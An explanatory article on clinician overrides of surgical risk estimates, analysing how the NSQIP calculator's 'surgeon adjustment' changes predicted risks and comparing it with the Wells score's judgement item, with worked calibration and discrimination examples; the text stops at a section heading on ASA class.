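# Clinician override of risk estimates: the NSQIP surgeon adjustment and whether clinical judgement improves prediction

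## What is a clinical risk estimate, and what does it mean to override one?

A clinical risk estimate is the probability that one patient will have a stated outcome within a stated time, such as death within 30 days of an operation. A risk model calculates the estimate from a few facts about the patient, using a formula fitted to the records of earlier patients. Some tools built on these models let the clinician change the result, and that change is an override. The best-known example is the Surgical Risk Calculator of the American College of Surgeons' National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP), which lets a surgeon raise a patient's calculated risks.

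In an invented but ordinary case, an 82-year-old woman with bowel cancer comes to clinic to discuss planned surgery to remove part of her colon. A calculator puts her risk of dying within 30 days at 7%. The surgeon has just watched her need three attempts to get out of a chair, and her daughter mentions that she has lost weight and no longer goes out alone. She is frail, meaning that age-related decline across several organ systems has reduced her ability to cope with stress. *Frailty is Associated With Poor Outcomes Following Emergency Laparotomy* cites this definition from the World Health Organisation. The calculator's questions didn't cover these signs of frailty, and the surgeon thinks 7% is too low.

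### Where the 7% comes from

The patient is invented but the formula is real. It belongs to the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT), which, according to NCEPOD's *The Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT)*, British researchers derived from a study of patients in 326 UK hospitals. (NCEPOD is the National Confidential Enquiry into Patient Outcome and Death.)

SORT uses logistic regression, the standard method for predicting whether an event will happen. A probability must be between 0 and 1, so the method works with the odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A risk of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the logit, can take any value, and the model calculates it as a constant plus a fixed amount for each of the patient's characteristics. Fitting the model means finding the constant and the amounts that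 make the recorded outcomes of past patients most probable.

*Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) to predict 30-day postoperative mortality* (Semenas, Helleberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the whole equation, so anyone can calculate the woman's estimate by hand. The constant is −7.366, and planned surgery adds nothing to it. She scores 1.411 for grade III on the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) scale of general health, 1.591 for being 80 or over, 0.667 for cancer, 0.712 for a high-risk specialty (here gastrointestinal surgery) and 0.381 if her operation is in the top band of severity.

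logit = −7.366 + 1.411 + 1.591 + 0.667 + 0.712 + 0.381 = −2.604

odds = e^(−2.604) ≈ 0.074

probability = 0.074 / 1.074 ≈ 0.069, or about 7%

The model adds up contributions to the logarithm of the odds, so each characteristic multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. For ASA grade III the factor is about 4.1. If the anaesthetist had put her in grade II, her estimated risk would have been 1.8% instead of 7%. That is a large difference, and Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024) point out in *Perioperative risk scores* that clinicians often disagree about the grade. Some of her frailty may already be included in the 7% through her age and ASA grade.

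A calculator with many inputs can still omit relevant facts about a patient. The version of the NSQIP calculator described in the American College of Surgeons' *About the ACS Risk Calculator* is based on more than five million operations from 2016 to 2020 and uses the planned procedure and 20 facts about the patient. The original inputs, listed in *Development and Evaluation of the Universal ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* (Bilimoria, Liu and colleagues, 2013), included a three-level item for how dependent the patient is on others, but no frailty scale.

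The surgeon and the formula may both be right about the woman. An estimate of 7% means that about 7 of every 100 patients with the same entries will die. Suppose that 30 of the 100 are frail and have a risk of 14%, while the other 70 are robust and have a risk of 4%. About 7 of the 100 will then die, as the model predicts. If the woman is one of the frail patients, the surgeon is also right to say that her risk is double the estimate. The surgeon has private information, meaning facts about the patient that a clinician can perceive but that are not among the model's inputs.

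The evidence that frailty works like this is mixed. Frailty does predict death. *Comparison of the clinical frailty score (CFS) to the National Emergency Laparotomy* cites a UK study in which 20% of patients aged 65 or over were frail on admission for emergency surgery, and greater frailty was associated with higher mortality at 30 and 90 days. But frailty may add little to a model that already includes age and illness. The meta-analysis *Frailty using the Clinical Frailty Scale* found two studies that added a frailty score to existing tools for emergency abdominal surgery. The score improved the tools for older patients in one study, but in the other it did not help distinguish patients who would die from those who would survive. Bilimoria and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own calculator, suggesting that its other predictors may already indirectly reflect illnesses that nobody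 enters, in which case a further correction would gain nothing.

### What clinicians do with the number

The College gives two purposes for its calculator, surgical decision-making and informed consent. The decision is whether to operate and, if so, which operation to choose. Wong, Harris and colleagues (2020) note in *Developing and validating subjective and objective risk-assessment measures for predicting mortality* that consent in the UK carries a legal duty to give patients an individual assessment of risk. They also describe a use that patients rarely see, allocating critical care beds. A high estimate can reserve a bed for the night after surgery, and hospitals sometimes cancel operations at the last minute because no such bed is free. An estimate that is too high can therefore lead to the cancellation of another patient's operation.

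Surgeons can also use a risk estimate to persuade others. In interviews reported in *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators*, emergency surgeons described using calculators to check their own estimates, but also as leverage once they had made up their minds. One said that a calculator was useful for anyone who wanted to "stack the deck against surgery". Being able to change the estimate gives a surgeon more leverage.

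Clinicians often don't consult a risk calculator. In the survey *Attitudes about use of preoperative risk assessment tools*, 20.8% of surgeons in one American health system used one most or all of the time. In 78.9% of the 22,631 operations that Wong and colleagues studied in the UK, Australia and New Zealand, the team estimated the risk of death using only clinical judgement, the ASA grade or both. For most patients, the realistic alternative to an overridden estimate is probably an unaided guess rather than the model's own figure.

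### Ranking patients and getting the level right

To say that an override improved an estimate, one needs a measure of how good estimates are. Three are in common use.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to the patients who go on to have the event. The usual measure is the c-statistic, which for yes-or-no outcomes equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). Suppose that of five surgical patients, the two who died had estimated risks of death of 20% and 6%, and the three who survived had estimates of 10%, 4% and 2%. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs. The patient who died had the higher estimate in five of them, so the c-statistic is 5/6, or 0.83. A c-statistic of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

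Calibration is agreement between estimated risks and observed rates. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) write in *Calibration* that among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 in 100 should have the event. If 500 patients have an estimated 10% risk of death and 25 die instead of the expected 50, the estimate for that group is twice the observed rate.

The Brier score takes the difference between each estimate and what happened (1 for an event, 0 for none), squares it, and averages over all patients. Lower scores are better. An estimate of 20% adds 0.64 to the sum if the patient dies and 0.04 if the patient lives. The score depends on both how well the estimates rank patients and how closely they match actual event rates, which is why Bilimoria and colleagues thought it perhaps the most appropriate measure for their calculator. It needs a benchmark because almost any set of low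 estimates scores close to zero when the event is rare. Their model's Brier score for death was 0.011, compared with 0.0132 for giving every patient the average risk of 1.3%.

A tool can rank patients well by risk and still overestimate the risk for every one of them. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 8 of the 800 at lower risk die and 20 of the 200 at higher risk die, for a total of 28 deaths.

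| Estimates | Lower-risk group (800) | Higher-risk group (200) | Deaths expected (28 observed) | c-statistic | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool as it stands | 2% | 20% | 56 | 0.76 | 0.0280 |
| Every estimate halved | 1% | 10% | 28 | 0.76 | 0.0259 |
| Same figure for everyone | 2.8% | 2.8% | 28 | 0.50 | 0.0272 |

Halving every estimate makes the tool's calibration exact but does not change its c-statistic, because the patients stay in the same order. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Dividing all of a cancer model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but no patient would then seem to need major surgery. In the table, the tool's original estimates have a slightly worse Brier score than giving every patient the same estimate, although they rank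 patients reasonably well.

Surgical risk models can rank patients well and still overestimate their risk. Wong and colleagues tested three models, including SORT, and found AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.90, but all three predicted too many deaths. Semenas and colleagues found that SORT had an AUROC of 0.91 and good calibration in Swedish hospitals, though they cite work from New Zealand in which it ranked patients very well but greatly overestimated their risk. Calibration can also worsen over time. Bedford and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, a model for heart surgery, drifted as patients and practice changed, until its predicted mortality was more than double the observed rate.

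Poor calibration can change how many patients are treated. The 2019 paper on calibration compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk with almost the same AUC, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham model. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2, which was well calibrated, would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment. The Framingham version, whose estimates were too high, would select 206.

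An override can change the level of the risk estimates, their ranking, or both. A surgeon who doubled the odds for every patient would change the calibration but not the c-statistic. The ranking changes only when the surgeon adjusts the estimates for some patients differently from others, and it improves only if the surgeon picks the right patients.

### Three acts that share a name

People use the word "override" for three different acts.

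A clinician can change the estimate, for example by raising the woman's 7% to 12% and telling her 12% when asking for her consent. An override that moves the figure up or down, rather than discarding it, is an adjustment.

A clinician can also change the risk category. Many tools label patients as low or high risk depending on which side of a probability threshold they fall. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is to plan more extensive surgery at 10% or above, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer that gets the right one. A clinician may move a patient at 7% into the high-risk group without changing the 7% estimate. The new label is less informative than a new number, since the clinician could believe the risk is 11% or 60%.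 Researchers can still check whether relabelled patients went on to have more events, but they cannot calculate a Brier score from a label alone.

A clinician can also accept both the estimate and the category but still decide differently. The surgeon may believe the 7% and book a critical care bed anyway. The woman may believe it too and refuse the operation because she fears losing her independence more than dying. When clinicians in ADNEX's field were asked, in effect, what risk threshold they would use, those from different countries gave answers from 5% to 40%, so two of them could agree that a patient's risk is 7% and still choose different operations. Dismissing a drug-interaction alert is the same kind of override, because the prescriber rejects advice without offering a competing estimate.

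A clinician's decision to go against what a risk estimate suggests may be wise or foolish, but it is not a competing prediction that can be checked against outcomes. From here on, "override" therefore means only a change to the estimate or to the risk category.

### Two questions to keep apart

Overriding a risk estimate raises two questions, and it is easy to take a yes to one as a yes to both. The first is whether the clinician holds private information. This is a question about people, and it is close to the old debate over clinical versus statistical prediction. The second is a design question, which is whether the override feature turns that information into a better estimate.

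In the earlier example, the woman's true risk is 14% but the calculator shows 7%, so the surgeon is right that the figure is too low. If the surgeon's only option is a button that raises it to 25%, pressing it replaces an error of 7 percentage points with an error of 11. The NSQIP adjustment similarly offers fixed steps rather than a free choice of number.

If a model is poorly calibrated, a surgeon's sound judgement can also make its estimate worse. In the table above, the tool estimates a 2% risk for lower-risk patients, whose real rate is 1%. Suppose one of them is frail enough to have twice the usual risk, so her true risk is 2%. Her surgeon correctly judges the effect of her frailty and doubles the tool's estimate to 4%, although the original 2% was correct. Conversely, if a tool underestimates everyone's risk, a surgeon with no special insight into any patient will improve its calibration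 by raising every estimate a little.

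## How does the NSQIP surgeon adjustment change the numbers?

The NSQIP calculator offers the surgeon three settings. The first leaves every estimate unchanged, and the other two raise the estimates by one or two standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average.) For one common bowel operation, even the smaller adjustment raises an average patient's estimated risk of death from 1.2% to 9.6%.

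### The calculator, then and now

Bilimoria and colleagues built the 2013 version from the records of 1,414,006 patients operated on at 393 hospitals between January 2009 and June 2012. They used 21 predictors to estimate the risk of eight outcomes within 30 days. Twenty describe the patient, and the other represents the operation by its Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) code, the standard American label for a medical procedure. The researchers first estimated the risk of each outcome for each code, then entered that estimate into a logistic regression along with the patient's characteristics. This let a single calculator cover 1,557 procedures.

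The College has since replaced the regression with gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. Cohen, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the change in *The Accuracy of the NSQIP Universal Surgical Risk Calculator Compared to Operation-Specific Calculators*. They trained the new model on 80% of 5,020,713 operations and kept the rest for testing. The current calculator covers 19 outcomes and uses data from 874 hospitals. According to the American College of Surgeons' *Welcome to the ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator*, it is at version 4.0.4, with parameters last updated in April 2026.

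The 2013 list of inputs included a previous cardiac event, such as an old heart attack, but the list that Cohen and colleagues give does not. A surgeon could once enter such an event directly. Now it can affect the estimate only indirectly, for instance through the ASA grade or the surgeon's adjustment.

The calculator still offers the adjustment. The American College of Surgeons' *Risk Calculator Frequently Asked Questions* describes a "Surgeon Adjustment of Risk" button on the results screen, the third of the calculator's four steps. Some figures in the FAQ, such as its count of 4.3 million operations, are older than the current model, so it is good evidence that the button exists but weaker evidence of exactly how the button works in version 4.0.4.

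### What each setting does

The surgeon enters the patient's details and sees the estimates before deciding whether to change them. Scotton, La Greca and colleagues (2023) list the three options in *Can the American College of Surgeons NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator Accurately Predict*. Setting 1, the default, means no adjustment is necessary, setting 2 means the risk is "somewhat higher" than estimated, and setting 3 means it is "significantly higher". The College tells surgeons to adjust the estimates only when a patient has significant risk factors that the entered predictors don't capture.

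Bilimoria and colleagues described the calculation behind these words in 2013. For each outcome, it uses the mean and standard deviation of the risks that the model predicts for all patients who had a given procedure. A Surgeon Adjustment Score (SAS) of 2 corresponds to the mean plus one standard deviation, and an SAS of 3 to the mean plus two.

The researchers calculated the effect of the adjustment for hemicolectomy, the removal of about half of the colon. The first three columns of figures below are theirs. The fourth converts the change from SAS 1 to SAS 2 into a change in the odds. The last is the c-statistic they report for the same model across all colon operations.

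| Outcome | SAS 1 | SAS 2 | SAS 3 | Odds at SAS 2 compared with SAS 1 | c-statistic, colon surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.2% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 8.7 times | 0.91 |
| Cardiac event | 1.1% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 3.8 times | 0.83 |
| Pneumonia | 2.3% | 6.0% | 9.6% | 2.7 times | 0.81 |
| Urinary tract infection | 3.1% | 5.7% | 8.2% | 1.9 times | 0.71 |
| Any morbidity | 22.1% | 34.3% | 46.5% | 1.8 times | 0.72 |
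| Blood clot in a vein | 2.0% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 1.7 times | 0.72 |
| Surgical site infection | 12.4% | 17.6% | 22.8% | 1.5 times | 0.65 |

("Any morbidity" means at least one complication from a long list.)

The odds of death at 1.2% are 0.012/0.988, or about 0.0121. At 9.6% they are 0.096/0.904, or about 0.106, which is nearly nine times as high. The same adjustment raises the odds of any morbidity from 0.284 to 0.522, which is not quite double. At SAS 3 the odds of death are 18 times their starting value, and the odds of morbidity are three times theirs.

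A surgeon who chooses "somewhat higher" on the NSQIP screen increases the odds ninefold, which is very large for one piece of clinical information. In the SORT model, moving a patient from ASA grade II (mild general illness) to grade III (severe) multiplies the odds of death by about four, roughly half as much.

The step for death is so large because the predicted risks of death are very unevenly distributed. Most hemicolectomy patients have a low estimate, but the highest estimate was 95.7%, and a few patients with very high estimates raise the standard deviation to about 8.4 percentage points, seven times the mean.

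The 1.2% may not be a true mean, because it fits poorly with a standard deviation of 8.4 points. When estimates are well calibrated, the average estimate among the patients who die equals (mean² + standard deviation²) / mean, which here is about 60%. Bilimoria and colleagues report an average of only 29% among patients who died after colon surgery of all kinds. They label the 1.2% a mean, but it may be closer to a median, the estimate for the middle patient when all are ranked by risk. In that case, the scale starts from a typical patient's risk but moves in steps whose size reflects the unusually sick patients.

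### A step up, or a jump to a fixed value?

The hemicolectomy figures show the adjustment for a patient whose own estimate equals the mean. For any other patient, the rule has two possible readings. If a patient's estimated risk of death is 5%, the calculator might add a standard deviation to that estimate, giving 13.4%, or it might raise the estimate to the fixed value for the procedure, 9.6%.

The current FAQ supports the first reading. In it, the College writes that the adjustment increases the predicted risk for all outcomes by one or two standard deviations, and mentions no fixed value or ceiling.

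The 2013 paper favours the second reading, in which each setting is a level to which the calculator raises the patient's estimate. Bilimoria and colleagues state that a patient whose estimate is already above the SAS 3 value keeps that estimate, because it is higher than the maximum adjustment. A note to their hemicolectomy figures applies the same rule to SAS 2. The rule would make little sense if each setting were an amount to add, since a patient at 17% would go up to 25.4% at SAS 2 while a slightly sicker patient at 18% would stay at 18%. Scotton and colleagues, who ran 2,749 Italian patients through the calculator at all three settings, also describe the adjustment as a move to one or two standard deviations from the procedure's mean.

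The fixed-value reading is better supported, at least for the calculator's original design. The table shows how much the adjusted risk depends on which reading is correct. The "step added" columns follow the FAQ's wording and apply no ceiling.

| Patient's own estimate | SAS 2, step added | SAS 2, fixed value | SAS 3, step added | SAS 3, fixed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.9% | 9.6% | 17.2% | 17.9% |
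| 5% | 13.4% | 9.6% | 21.7% | 17.9% |
| 7% | 15.4% | 9.6% | 23.7% | 17.9% |
| 12% | 20.4% | 12% | 28.7% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 28.4% | 20% | 36.7% | 20% |

The 7% row could describe the frail 82-year-old woman whose true risk of death was 14%, if the NSQIP calculator had given her the same 7% that SORT did. Her surgeon's adjusted estimate would then depend on the calculator's design, even with the same knowledge of her. If the calculator adds a step, SAS 2 gives 15.4%, which is close to the truth. If it uses fixed values, the surgeon must choose between 9.6%, which is too low, and 17.9%, which is too high, though both are nearer to 14% than the original estimate.

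Fixed values also discard information. Before adjustment, the model estimates that a patient at 5% is ten times as likely to die as a patient at 0.5%. If a surgeon sets both to SAS 2, both get 9.6% and the difference disappears. For a patient at 20%, the button does nothing, so the surgeon cannot record that the patient's risk is even higher than the model estimates.

On either reading, the healthiest patients get the largest relative increase. Raising a patient from 0.5% to 9.6% multiplies the odds of death by 21, but raising a patient from 5% to 9.6% only doubles them. Adding the same step to both risks instead multiplies the odds by about 19 and 3. In a logistic regression, a risk factor usually multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount. If frailty doubled the odds of death, it would take a patient at 0.5% to about 1% and a patient at 5% to about 9.5%. No setting of the button gives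 the patient at 0.5% an increase nearly that small.

### What the standard deviation measures

The size of the steps is not based on a confidence interval, although Bilimoria and colleagues justify it by writing that the estimates have one and that the SAS lets a surgeon raise the risk within it.

A confidence interval shows how precisely a figure has been estimated, and it narrows as the data grow. The standard deviation here describes how much predicted risk varies from one patient to another. It doesn't shrink with more data, because patients still differ in how sick they are. Suppose 10,000 people had a hemicolectomy and their predicted risks of death had a standard deviation of 8.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for their average predicted risk would extend only about 0.16 points either side of the average. The interval around one patient's estimate would be wider, but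 it would also narrow with more data.

The adjustment is meant to allow for facts that the model lacks, so a surgeon needs to know how much true risk varies among patients with identical entries. Neither quantity quite measures this. In the earlier example, 100 patients had the same 7% estimate, but 30 had a true risk of 14% and 70 had a true risk of 4%, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. That figure measures variation the model does not capture, whereas the NSQIP step measures something close to the opposite, the variation it already captures.

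As a result, the better a model separates high-risk from low-risk patients, the more widely its predictions spread and the larger the surgeon's step becomes. The hemicolectomy figures follow this pattern closely. Death has the highest c-statistic and by far the largest step in the odds, followed on both measures by cardiac events and then pneumonia. Surgical site infection has the lowest c-statistic and the smallest step. The button therefore makes larger changes to the odds for outcomes where a surgeon probably has less to add to the model's prediction.

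### One button for every outcome

The surgeon cannot adjust one outcome without adjusting the others. A surgeon may have good reason to expect a wound infection, for example because the skin around the planned incision is in poor condition, but no reason to expect a death. Choosing SAS 2 for such a patient at average risk raises the estimated chance of infection from 12.4% to 17.6%, which may be about right. It also raises the estimated chance of death to 9.6%, and the surgeon and patient may spend most of their conversation on that figure.

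In an Italian study, Scotton and colleagues looked at emergency operations for conditions such as appendicitis and bowel obstruction in six hospitals. Without any adjustment, the calculator predicted deaths almost exactly but was far out on several other outcomes. Applying the same adjustment to every outcome would therefore fit these errors poorly.

| Outcome | Events predicted | Events observed |
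|---|---|---|
| Death | 133 | 131 |
| Cardiac complication | 41 | 119 |
| Surgical site infection | 116 | 300 |
| Renal failure | 26 | 84 |
| Blood clot in a vein | 43 | 24 |
| Readmission | 220 | 135 |

Scotton and colleagues then recalculated the outcomes that the tool had underestimated. For most of these, SAS 3 brought the predicted total closest to the observed one, and they concluded that the adjustment improved calibration. They could choose the best setting for each outcome because they were working with data on past patients, whereas a surgeon in clinic has to use one setting for all outcomes. Using SAS 3 to correct the figure for renal failure would have made a nearly perfect prediction of deaths less accurate and worsened the overestimate of readmissions.

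The researchers applied each setting to the whole group, without anyone judging individual patients. This corrects a general shortfall in the estimates. A statistician could also do that by recalibrating the model for Italian hospitals, and could adjust each outcome separately.

### The estimate can only go up

An 82-year-old who cycles every day and an 82-year-old who struggles to get out of a chair may have the same entries in the calculator. The surgeon can raise the second patient's estimated risk but cannot lower the first's, although the College warns on the calculator's home page that factors outside the estimate may "increase or decrease" the risk.

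Allowing only increases distorts the total. Suppose that 10,000 hemicolectomy patients each have an estimated 1.2% risk of death and that the model is well calibrated, so that 120 of them die. Surgeons raise 1,000 of these patients to 9.6%. The mean prediction is now

0.9 × 1.2% + 0.1 × 9.6% = 2.04%

or 204 expected deaths. The adjustment has changed nothing about the patients, and 120 still die. The estimates were right on average before the surgeons touched them and are now 70% too high.

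Suppose the surgeons chose those 1,000 patients perfectly and the true risk in this group is 9.6%. The group then accounts for 96 of the 120 deaths, which leaves 24 among the other 9,000 patients, a risk of about 0.27%. The surgeons' estimates for the first group are exactly right, but everyone else still has an estimate of 1.2%, more than four times too high, and the predicted total is still 204 deaths. A calibrated average already includes the frail patients, so when a surgeon raises their estimates, the estimates for the remaining patients should fall. The calculator has no setting to lower them.

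The size of the distortion depends on how often surgeons use the adjustment, and the 10% used here is only an assumption. Among patients with a 1.2% predicted risk of death, each additional 1% moved to SAS 2 raises the predicted number of deaths by 7%, and each additional 1% moved to SAS 3 raises it by about 14%. The distortion is much smaller for common complications. If surgeons raise one patient in ten from 22.1% to 34.3%, the mean predicted risk of any morbidity rises to 23.3%, a relative increase of about 6%.

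These calculations assume that the model's original estimates are accurate, which is a fair assumption for hospitals like those that supplied the data. Scotton, Del Zotto and colleagues (2020), in *Is the ACS-NSQIP Risk Calculator Accurate in Predicting Adverse Postoperative Outcomes*, describe a 2016 check on 2.7 million operations at participating hospitals that found only slight errors. The College's analysts then recalibrated the model until predicted and observed rates were very similar. Where a model underestimates risk, as the calculator did for several complications in Italy, raising estimates will bring the predicted total closer to the observed total, even if surgeons choose at random which patients' estimates to raise.

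A worse total does not show whether the adjustment is worthwhile for the patients who receive it. That depends on how their true risk compares with the original and adjusted estimates. The break-even point follows from the general theory of when adjustments help.

### What the developers tested

Before launch, Bilimoria and colleagues tested whether surgeons would use the score the same way. They wrote ten case scenarios of varying complexity, with illnesses or complications that the calculator doesn't ask about, and piloted them with ten surgeons. They then gave the scenarios to a convenience sample (whoever was available) of 80 surgeons at the College's 2012 Clinical Congress. Agreement ranged from 80% to 100% across the scenarios. The researchers took this as a sign that surgeons would apply the score similarly, but said it needed more evaluation.

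The definition of agreement was generous. Surgeons answered on a five-point scale, and an answer counted as agreement if it was within one point of the most common answer. If the most common answer was 3, then 2, 3 and 4 all counted, and surgeons who answered at random would have reached about 60% agreement. If 30 of the 80 surgeons chose 3, 25 chose 2 and 25 chose 4, agreement would be 100% even though most of them did not choose 3.

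A one-point difference matters a great deal on the calculator, which has three settings. For the average hemicolectomy patient, the estimated risk of death is 1.2% if the surgeon chooses SAS 1 and 9.6% if another surgeon chooses SAS 2. On a three-point scale where 2 is the most common answer, the same definition would count every possible response as agreement.

The test also used hypothetical patients, so nobody could check whether the ones that surgeons rated as riskier went on to do worse. Even close agreement among the 80 surgeons would not show that their ratings were accurate. The researchers acknowledged that because surgeons apply the SAS outside the modelling process, "there is no quantitative evidence that these adjusted risks are more accurate". They suggested that surgeons counsel patients with both the model's estimate and the adjusted one, which at least lets patients see how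 much of the number is the surgeon's opinion.

Later work by the same group gives some support to their other caveat, that the existing predictors may already reflect omitted illnesses. Cohen and colleagues compared the universal calculator with models for six specific types of operation. For five of the six, they also built versions with extra predictors, such as the texture of the pancreas or the diameter of an aneurysm. On average, these versions were not significantly more accurate than the universal calculator. The researchers suggest that the standard predictors may be strong enough to leave little for others to add, or that the specific models were based on far fewer patients, which could have cancelled out a real benefit. The extra predictors were items that hospital staff had recorded on a form, and did not include observations such as how a patient gets out of a chair, so the comparison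 provides little evidence about the signs that a surgeon picks up in person.

In its FAQ, the College says it leaves some variables out of the calculator because adding them would not significantly improve prediction, but it also offers the adjustment for patients with important risk factors that the calculator omits. Both can be true, since a factor may be too rare to improve the model's overall performance and still matter a great deal for the few patients who have it. An adjustment would suit those rare cases, provided surgeons left it unused most of the time.

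Researchers who test the calculator have often said little about the adjustment. Scotton and colleagues left the setting at 1 for all 317 patients in their 2020 pilot, so their results describe the model without the surgeon's adjustment. In *Predictive validity of the ACS-NSQIP surgical risk calculator in geriatric patients undergoing lumbar surgery*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2017) used all three settings, but assigned them afterwards by counting two extra risk factors in the records. This put 140 of 242 patients at a raised level and did not necessarily make the predictions more accurate. However, the study tested a counting rule rather than a surgeon's judgement, and its sample came from one hospital. Cohen, Liu and colleagues (2017) warn in *An Examination of American College of Surgeons NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator Accuracy* that small studies of similar patients at few hospitals can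 make the calculator appear to fail when it has not. Evidence on whether surgeons' own judgement predicts outcomes comes from a separate group of studies. According to a 2023 news release from the American College of Surgeons, one of them began with the question of whether it was possible "to adjust for intuition in a more precise way".

### Why adjustments leave little trace

The simplest test of whether the SAS works would be to collect a few thousand real adjustments and compare them with the patients' outcomes. The calculator's terms of use make this difficult. A hospital's electronic health record may open the calculator in a new browser window, but the College does not permit anyone to build it into another system or automate it.

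A hospital therefore cannot set up its records to capture each use of the adjustment automatically. To study it, staff would need to record, for every patient before the operation, the original estimates, the setting, the adjusted estimates and preferably the surgeon's reason. Busy surgeons are likely to skip some of this, and the cases they skip may differ from the ones they record. If they note only the final figure, nobody can later tell whether a 9.6% came from the model or the surgeon's adjustment.

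Researchers can calculate the model's estimates afterwards, as the Italian team did by entering 2,749 patients by hand and recording the results at each setting. However, they have no way to determine afterwards which setting the surgeon would have chosen at the time. The College could in principle log surgeons' choices on its website, but the predictors its researchers list include no name or record number, so a log of those entries alone would be hard to match to each patient's outcome.

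## In what other ways do clinical tools let clinicians alter an estimate?

The NSQIP adjustment is applied after the model calculates the risk, in steps whose size its designers fixed in advance. Other tools use the clinician's judgement as an input to the model, or combine it with the model's estimate using weights learned from past patients. Some let the clinician's judgement replace the estimate, and some have a clinician decide whether a warning is passed on. The designs differ mainly in who decides how much the judgement counts, and in whether anyone checks that decision against patient outcomes.

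### The Wells score

A subjective input is a clinician's judgement that the model uses as a predictor, with a weight fixed in advance. The Wells score includes a well-known example. Doctors use the score to decide whether to order a CT scan when they suspect a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lungs. *A comparative analysis of the diagnostic performances of four clinical probability models*, a study from sub-Saharan Africa, gives both versions of the score.

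| Item | Original points | Simplified points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical signs of a clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg | 3 | 1 |
| Alternative diagnosis less likely than embolism | 3 | 1 |
| Previous embolism or deep vein clot | 1.5 | 1 |
| Heart rate above 100 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Recent surgery or immobilisation | 1.5 | 1 |
| Coughing up blood | 1 | 1 |
| Cancer | 1 | 1 |

In the two-level version of the original score, embolism is "likely" above 4 points and "unlikely" at 4 or below. Patients in the "likely" group go straight to a scan. Those in the "unlikely" group have a blood test for D-dimer, a substance that rises when the body forms and breaks down clots. If the test is negative, the doctor can rule out embolism without a scan.

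In an invented example, a 58-year-old man becomes breathless ten days after a hip replacement and has a heart rate of 110. He gets 1.5 points for the operation and 1.5 for his pulse. Two doctors could agree on every observable fact about him and still score him differently. If his doctor thinks pneumonia is the more likely explanation, he stays at 3 points and embolism is "unlikely". If the doctor thinks embolism is more likely, he has 6 points and needs a scan.

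However, the item can move a patient from "unlikely" to "likely" only if the rest of the checklist adds up to between 1.5 and 4 points. A patient with none of the other features scores 3 points and stays "unlikely", however sure the doctor is. In a three-level version of the checklist, 2 to 6 points means moderate risk, so the man with the new hip is at moderate risk whichever doctor sees him.

The original score's points came from a regression on patients whose diagnosis was later established, so outcomes determined the weight of the clinician's judgement. The simplified version gives every item one point to make the arithmetic easier, which reduces the judgement from 3 of 12.5 possible points to 1 of 7. It rates embolism "likely" at more than 1 point, and the man already has 2, so he is rated "likely" whatever his doctor thinks.

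Doctors may also interpret the item differently. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of embolism at 40%, pneumonia at 35% and heart failure at 25%. Embolism earns 3 points if the doctor compares it with each alternative separately, but none if the doctor compares it with all the alternatives combined. The case report *Can the Complexity of Diagnosing Pulmonary Embolism in Patients With Obesity* describes a criticism by Aberegg and colleagues, who read the item the second way and objected to including such a subjective step in a score meant to be objective. Some versions award the points if embolism is at least as likely as any alternative, so a tie also counts.

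The revised Geneva score is similar to the Wells score but has no judgement item. *Advances in the Diagnosis of Venous Thromboembolism*, a literature review, cites a meta-analysis in which the Wells score had an AUC of 0.91 among older hospital patients and the revised Geneva score 0.69. *Which Is More Valuable in the Diagnosis of Pulmonary Thromboembolism?* also found a higher AUC for the Wells score than for a modified Geneva score, and suggested that the judgement item might be the reason, at least when experienced clinicians apply the score.

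A smaller study, *Brief cardiovascular imaging with pocket-size ultrasound devices*, gives enough detail to see where an advantage might come from. It classified the same 100 patients with both scores, and 24 of them had an embolism.

| Class | Wells: patients | Wells: embolisms | Revised Geneva: patients | Revised Geneva: embolisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74 | 10 | 54 | 9 |
| Intermediate | 24 | 12 | 44 | 13 |
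| High | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Treating the three classes as a ranking gives a c-statistic of 0.72 for Wells and 0.63 for Geneva. The two scores put almost the same number of embolisms in the low class. Wells did better because it put only 12 patients without an embolism in the intermediate class, compared with 31 for Geneva. We would expect this if doctors recognised pneumonia or heart failure well and withheld the 3 points, but with 24 embolisms, the difference could also be due to chance.

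By contrast, *Elderly Population with COVID-19 and the Accuracy of Clinical Scales and D-Dimer* found a better AUC for Geneva than for Wells. Wells put 35.3% of the patients who had an embolism in its low class and Geneva put 5.9% there, although the group was so small that 5.9% appears to mean one person. COVID-19 can itself explain breathlessness, so doctors may have withheld the Wells points for embolism being the most likely diagnosis from patients who had both conditions. Patients with several illnesses nearly always have a plausible alternative diagnosis, and the Wells score detected none of the embolisms in the three such patients described in the case report on obesity.

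All of these studies compare whole checklists that differ in more than the judgement item. To measure what that item contributes, researchers would need to score the same patients on the Wells checklist with and without it.

### ASA class, a judgement inside the NSQIP calculator

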